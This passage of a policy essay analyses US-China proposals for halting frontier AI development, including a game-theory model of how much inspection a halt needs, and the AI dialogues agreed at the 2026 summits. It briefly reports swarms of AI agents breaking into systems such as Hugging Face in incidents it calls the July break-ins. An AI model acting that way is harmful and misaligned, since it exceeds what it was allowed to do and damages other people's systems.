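Plan A also includes a penalty for leaving the deal. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, which quotes the scenario, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its chips abroad rather than let its rival seize them, and both would resume the race with much less compute. It is hard to imagine either government agreeing to this, but the arrangement addresses a weakness of the other designs, which leave a departing country with all its chips.

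Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* surveys earlier arms-control and environmental agreements and finds that none specifies what would show that its purpose had been achieved. Most only set out how a country may leave. Finke proposes a five-year limit on training compute, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely raising the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the halt by two years or end it.

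A country could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so the parties could respond if an outsider started to build one. But if the limit has a fixed end date, companies can spend the halt preparing for a burst of development when it expires.

### The cost of being inspected

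The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because a country that is open enough to reassure its rival can also put itself in danger. Gan cites their argument but does not model this risk. An inspector who can tell that a laboratory is not training a new model may also learn how it trained the last one. Chinese laboratories stay close partly by using American methods, so inspections might narrow the gap that a freeze was supposed to preserve.

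China has similar worries. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai objects that American chip rules would make applicants disclose sensitive details, such as what a data centre is for, in a largely one-way process. Mutual inspection would make the process two-way, but both countries would still have to reveal sensitive details.

Choussat and Khoja reply that the secrets are leaking anyway, through staff who change jobs, published research and espionage. Plan A goes further and makes the research public, leaving little to steal. Near-equality should also help, because two laboratories with similar models have less to learn from each other. But none of this protects military information, because inspectors would also learn where a country's data centres are and how to disable them, which is just as useful to a rival with equally advanced AI.

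### When is cheating a bad bet?

Gan works out how much inspection a halt needs by treating it as a game. Each country either keeps to the halt or secretly advances. The values of survival, control and development costs are the same as in Gan's earlier comparison of racing and standing still. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both countries stop, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Each country's payoffs are then:

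| | Rival stops | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country stops | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without inspections, each country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1.0 instead of the 2.5 each would get if both halted. Inspections help if the honest country discovers cheating in time and restarts its own development, because the cheating country then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. The threat to restart is believable because the honest country gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting.

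Suppose that inspections would uncover a breakout at an average rate of *m* findings a month, and that the response window is *w* months. The chance of catching the cheat in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Cheating is no better than complying if

1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) + 3.2 × e^(−*mw*) ≤ 2.5,

which means that *m* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5)/*w*, or about 0.383/*w*. With a 12-month window, inspections have to produce 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months.

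Inspections also cost money, and Gan sets the price at 27 for each unit of *m*. A halt is worth 1.5 more than a race to each country, so neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings a month. The halt can work because it requires only 0.032. The required rate reaches 0.056 when the window is 6.9 months, and with any shorter window the inspections cost more than the halt is worth.

The required rate is surprisingly low because it only has to make cheating not worth the risk. At that rate, inspections would have a 32 per cent chance of catching a breakout in time, so a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. To cut that to one time in ten, inspections would have to produce 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for. Gan's result may be enough for a government that trusts its rival to weigh the risks rationally, but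 it would hardly be enough for a government that fears its rival is reckless.

### Why the window shrinks

In Gan's example, compute keeps doubling every six months during the halt. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but a secret project that starts later has more chips and can close the gap faster.

| Months into the halt | Response window | Findings needed each month | Does the halt hold? |
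|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.044 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

The window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, inspections could still deter a breakout, but neither country would consider them worthwhile. If the honest country needs two months to restart after a discovery, the limit comes at month 10.9 instead.

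Both Finke's five-year term and Plan A's five-year pause are much longer than this. In Gan's model, the window shrinks only because compute grows, so freezing the number of chips would keep it from shrinking. Plan A instead builds more data centres to speed up safety research. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* calls the extra compute "dry tinder", because a badly run pause could leave the world with more compute and make later progress faster and more dangerous.

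### What parity does to the result

The example assumes a follower that is six months behind and does little research of its own. Stronger followers with the same lag would catch up sooner after a breakout, so the leader would have less time to respond.

| Follower's own research, as a share of the leader's pace | Response window at the start | Last month in which the halt holds |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
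| 27% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 42% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 71% | 6.0 months | Never |
| 100% | 4.4 months | Never |

If the follower has as much compute as the leader, deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much inspection as in the original example, or 0.087 findings a month. Neither country would pay for more than 0.056 findings a month, so under these assumptions the halt fails on the first day.

China is not in that position. With a ninth of America's compute, it might do research at about a third of the American pace. By interpolation, the halt would then hold for about six months. If we compare leading companies instead, the American advantage is only 3.5 to one, the window is about seven months, and the halt would barely start.

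Countries with equally capable models need a different test. When neither is ahead, any secret progress puts the cheat in front immediately. If being in front were decisive in itself, the response window would be zero and no amount of inspection would deter cheating. Gan therefore asks how large a lead the cheat would need. Suppose that a breakout is decisive once it has covered as much ground as a full-speed programme covers in its first Δ months. At month *d* of the halt, the window is

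*w* = (1/*γ*) ln[1 + (e^(*γΔ*) − 1)e^(−*γd*)],

where *γ* is the rate at which research capacity grows. In the example, capacity doubles every year. The window equals Δ at the start and shrinks as compute grows.

| Lead needed to be decisive | Last month in which the halt holds |
|---|---|
| Any lead at all | Never |
| 6 months | Never |
| 9 months | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.4 |
| 18 months | 22.8 |

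Whether a halt would last depends on how big a lead a country would need to gain dominance, and so does the fear of falling behind. Someone who believes a few months would be enough has the strongest reason both to fear a Chinese lead and to doubt that a halt between equals would hold. Someone who thinks it would take a lead of a year or more has less reason to worry about either.

Parity may make a halt easier to agree on, because neither country would give up a likely victory by accepting a simple freeze. It may also make the halt harder to maintain, because each country would have less time to react if the other cheated.

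How long the halt lasts also depends on how well each country expects to do in a race. Gan assumes that each expects half of the control over AI, in which case the halt lasts until month 18.9. If the leader expects 60 per cent, the follower gains less from the halt and is more tempted to cheat, so the halt lasts only until month 2.9. If the leader expects 45 per cent, the follower gains more, and the halt lasts until month 25.7. The deal is therefore easier to keep when the follower would be slow to catch up but still expects to do well in a race.

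### Making a halt last longer

Cheaper inspections help the most. At half the price, the original halt holds until month 31.8, and a halt with a follower that has equal compute can at least begin. At double the price, even the original halt fails from the start. Governments therefore have a practical reason to pay for the secure chips and trusted data centres before they negotiate.

The two countries could also promise to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it. In Gan's simulation, that cuts the risk during a 36-month halt by about a third. When the game includes this reduction, the halt becomes more valuable and cheating less tempting, so a shorter window is enough and the deal holds until month 25.5. The benefit disappears if checking the research raises the cost of inspections by more than 27 per cent.

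Scher and colleagues considered a more drastic option, in which countries would dismantle their AI chips and the factories that make them. After that, a country that wanted to break out might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues rejected this option because people would lose the use of existing AI. But keeping the chips that run current models leaves other countries only a short time to respond if one breaks out.

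### How far to trust the numbers

Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs as illustrations, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The finding that a shorter window always requires more inspection is more dependable than the dates. The game leaves out false alarms, secret findings and disputes over evidence, any of which could make a real halt harder to keep. Repeated renewals could make it easier, since a country that cheats today loses the benefit of later agreements.

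The date also depends on what counts as losing. Gan assumes that the honest country loses its position once the cheating country overtakes it. But in Gan's example of a three-year halt by the leader alone, the follower overtakes the leader and the leader still finishes first. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains little by cheating and the window matters much less.

The halt can break down if a race is either more or less dangerous than the game assumes. The game uses a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, while Gan's main simulation gives 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather wait than race, so its threat to restart is not believable. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, but the halt then holds only until month 10.4. At 28 per cent, the threat is believable at once, but the halt is worth so little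 that it collapses almost immediately.

### Other countries and models already released

Even if the United States and China both honoured a halt, developers elsewhere could continue. Scher and colleagues would use export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, sabotage to stop the next developer from catching up within a couple of years. Astral Codex Ten considers other countries a minor problem, because the companies that design and make AI chips are in the United States, China or places that depend on them. But Epoch AI estimates that about 18 per cent of the world's AI compute is outside both countries, which is more than China has. American and Chinese companies use a good deal of it, so the two governments could enforce the halt on much of it through those companies, though they would still need the host countries to let inspectors in.

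Training on scattered computers is a smaller worry for now. The largest decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could assemble in secret.

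Open-weight models are harder to contain. The AI Futures Project advises against publishing the weights of frontier models during a deal, because a secret project could use them to speed up its research and users can easily remove their safeguards. That advice comes too late for models Chinese companies have already released. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to run a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, so even the draft treaty's strict cap would leave small groups free to use and modify such models without inspectors noticing. The closer open-weight models are to the frontier when a halt begins, the less a third country has to discover before it can overtake both signatories.

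## What have Washington and Beijing been willing to discuss?

Even if inspectors could check a halt, both governments would have to be willing to sign it. The fourth premise of the parity argument is that no mutual halt is available, and Bessent gives the usual reason, which is that China would refuse. China rejected the American calls for pacing within two days of Amodei's September essay, but less than two weeks later it agreed to talks with Washington on AI risks.

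### Beijing's answer to the calls for pacing

On September 14 the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper the global governance of AI. The commerce ministry was blunter, calling Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", Stan reported. Stan noted that the ministry was treating an executive's personal blog post as White House policy, although Trump had rejected a slowdown the day before.

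The state newspaper Global Times then argued that the two American camps wanted the same thing. In Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, the telecoms specialist Ma Jihua said that US officials wanted to preserve American dominance, while the companies wanted to stop competitors from catching up. "No company will actually slow down," Ma said, because each wants the others to slow down while it continues. OpenAI's 11-day stop later that month is weak evidence against Ma's claim, because it followed a security failure.

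Li Yong, a trade researcher, told the newspaper that talk of runaway AI was a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge. Ma and Li are not AI safety researchers, and they were speaking to a state newspaper, so their comments are better evidence of the government's public line than of what Chinese AI researchers believe.

Still, Amodei's plan gives Beijing good reason to be suspicious. The technology commentator Xiang Ligang, whom Stan also quotes, pointed out that Amodei wants to slow China down by restricting its access to chips, computing power and models, even though he accepts that pacing will eventually require China's cooperation. Amodei would let American companies slow down by no more than their lead, which the restrictions are meant to protect. If the plan worked, the Americans would finish level with China at worst and further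 ahead at best. China would also lose access to chips at once, while coordination with Beijing is the last of Amodei's three steps. The Soviet Union had a similar complaint about the order of steps in the Baruch Plan.

Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China chose not to slow down. His answer is chip controls, which make it safer for American companies to slow down first. The controls therefore make pacing easier to accept in Washington but harder in Beijing.

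### What Xi said about control

Xi Jinping was more conciliatory when he met Trump at the White House on September 24. According to *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries compete in AI but have even more scope to cooperate. He wanted them to keep discussing its risks and benefits, work together to prevent its misuse, and keep it under human control. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it.

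Xi's statement is compatible with his ministries' rejection of a slowdown. A government can want humans to stay in control of AI and still believe it can develop AI safely at full speed, which is roughly Amodei's position. Xi also said the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other. He was probably referring to American chip controls, in which case even his friendliest remarks repeated the objection the commerce ministry had made ten days earlier.

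### The Washington summit

Officials had begun discussing AI before the leaders met. China's commerce ministry announced on September 24 that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism during a recent round of talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent had used the previous weekend's meetings with Chinese officials to work on a channel for AI incidents.

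At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November 2026", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" that would next meet "in November 2026".

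The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the new term, "SI." According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), Trump prefers it because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The wording could matter in a treaty. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, so a limit on "SI" might cover every AI model or only models that nobody has built yet.

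Neither agreement limits what the two countries may develop. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The leaders left their wider competition over technology unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

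The incident channel could still be useful. If a swarm of American AI agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face attacked Chinese computers, Beijing might mistake the accident for an American cyberattack. A quick warning could prevent retaliation. During a halt, the same channel could help the two governments settle false alarms about secret training.

But a warning system depends on each government being willing to report its own failures. Berkowitz wrote that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

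Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963. The hotline did not depend on parity, and the two sides did not agree to limit missiles until SALT I, nine years later.

Two weeks before the summit, the Center for American Progress had suggested a more ambitious agenda, in which the two governments would explore pacing AI development, establish a way to define urgent safety concerns, and share AI research. The governments later planned to compare how they test models, which partly follows the suggestion to share research. They did not publish a definition of an urgent concern, though both sides need one to know when to use the incident channel. The announced results did not include pacing.

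### From Washington to Shenzhen

By September 28 China was describing the dialogue as an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent outlined Washington's goals on November 10, saying he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He added that more powerful AI would create new risks for the two governments to manage together. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down.

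Six days later the United States announced its new restrictions on rented chips. They took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met again, this time in Shenzhen. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the meeting lasted about an hour and was very friendly, but did not resolve the disputes over chips and export controls.

Trump and Bessent described three agreements on AI after the meeting. Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) gives a more general account:

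| What the Americans announced | Who announced it | What Xinhua reported |
|---|---|---|
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI | Trump, on November 19 | No mention of guardrails |
| Safety rules that the two countries will write together | Trump, on November 20 | Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks |
| Human involvement in all major military actions | Bessent, on November 20 | Xi said that AI must always stay under human control |

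BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that Trump admitted he and Xi "didn't get into the definition" of minimum guardrails. The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted his warning that rules could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control. The Russian state agency Sputnik reported Trump's statement about joint safety rules, which he made at a White House press conference.

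The most specific claim comes from Bessent, who told CNBC that the two leaders did not want AI to act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If Beijing confirms this, the understanding will be broader than the one President Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Requiring human approval for attacks also would not limit how powerful new models become.

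It is unclear whether the new dialogue held a separate session in November. Xinhua's report on Shenzhen does not mention one. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the promised exchange might be the leaders' meeting itself. If so, the first session under the new name was part of an hour of talks that also covered tariffs, farm goods and Iran.

### What might change Beijing's position

Leicht and Singer, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, do not think China's rejection of pacing is permanent. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), Singer attributes the rejection partly to China's fierce opposition to American containment. He thinks Beijing may change its mind as Chinese companies find more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

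The dangerous behaviour of American models changed Amodei's mind in much the same way. If Chinese laboratories are about six months behind, and models with similar abilities behave similarly, those laboratories might see something like the July break-ins in early 2027. It might happen later, because the American models involved were ahead of the public ones and Chinese companies have fewer chips to run large swarms of agents. A Chinese company might also keep such an incident quiet.

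On this view, parity could help because a country close behind the leader soon runs into the same problems. Chip controls that hold Chinese laboratories back would therefore also delay the experience most likely to persuade Beijing that the danger is real. Washington could partly make up for this delay by giving China detailed evidence from American incidents, though Chinese officials who regard the warnings as a trick might not believe it.

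Leicht also points to obstacles on the American side. The companies have not agreed on what pacing means, and it could refer to a model's capabilities, the compute used for research or the way a company divides its resources. The US government would have to support the idea before raising it abroad. Singer adds that the science of checking compliance is still at an early stage. Until the Americans settle these questions, they have no precise proposal to offer China.

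### Has parity made a difference?

The two governments began talks before most people in Washington thought Chinese models were close to American ones. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI risks in May 2024, eight months before DeepSeek released R1. Talks therefore did not require parity, although parity may have made them more urgent. Berkowitz interprets the September agreement as an acknowledgement that the two countries are serious competitors. Bessent had attributed China's interest in talks to America's lead. Both explanations are consistent with a gap of about half a year, which can be described as near-parity or as a lead.

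The autumn changes in the gap don't settle the matter either. American models pulled further ahead between the September and November summits, yet Xi asked for much the same thing at both. But the summits were only two months apart, and leaders usually prepare such statements well in advance. Other causes seem at least as likely to have brought the two sides together, including the summer's security incidents, growing public alarm and a trade truce that both governments wanted to keep.

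Parity has also given both sides a reason for distrust. Because the gap is narrow, an American offer to slow down looks like a trick to Beijing. Global Times cited Stanford's figure of a 2.7 per cent gap to explain why American companies were suddenly calling for a slowdown. The narrow gap also makes slowing down look reckless to Washington. After Shenzhen, Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

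The measures discussed so far would do little to weaken either country's position in the race. Governments can warn each other of accidents, compare testing methods and keep humans in charge of weapons whether their AI is equally advanced or years apart. Parity should matter more for an agreement that requires them to give something up, and the two governments have not publicly begun to negotiate one.

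This leaves the fourth premise largely untested. Beijing rejected a company executive's plan that included tighter chip controls on China, which is weak evidence of how it would respond if the American government offered to stop on equal terms. Washington has made no such offer in public, and Trump opposes even strong regulation at home. Beijing has not proposed a halt either. It could have told Amodei that it would slow down if the chip controls ended, but it dismissed the idea of slowing down. On this evidence, a mutual halt is unlikely soon, as much because of American reluctance as Chinese.

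Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they have to settle tariff cuts and the trade truce. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that the two sides may prefer to start with relatively easy subjects such as farm trade, partly to build trust. The easiest next step on AI would be to agree on which incidents each country must report.
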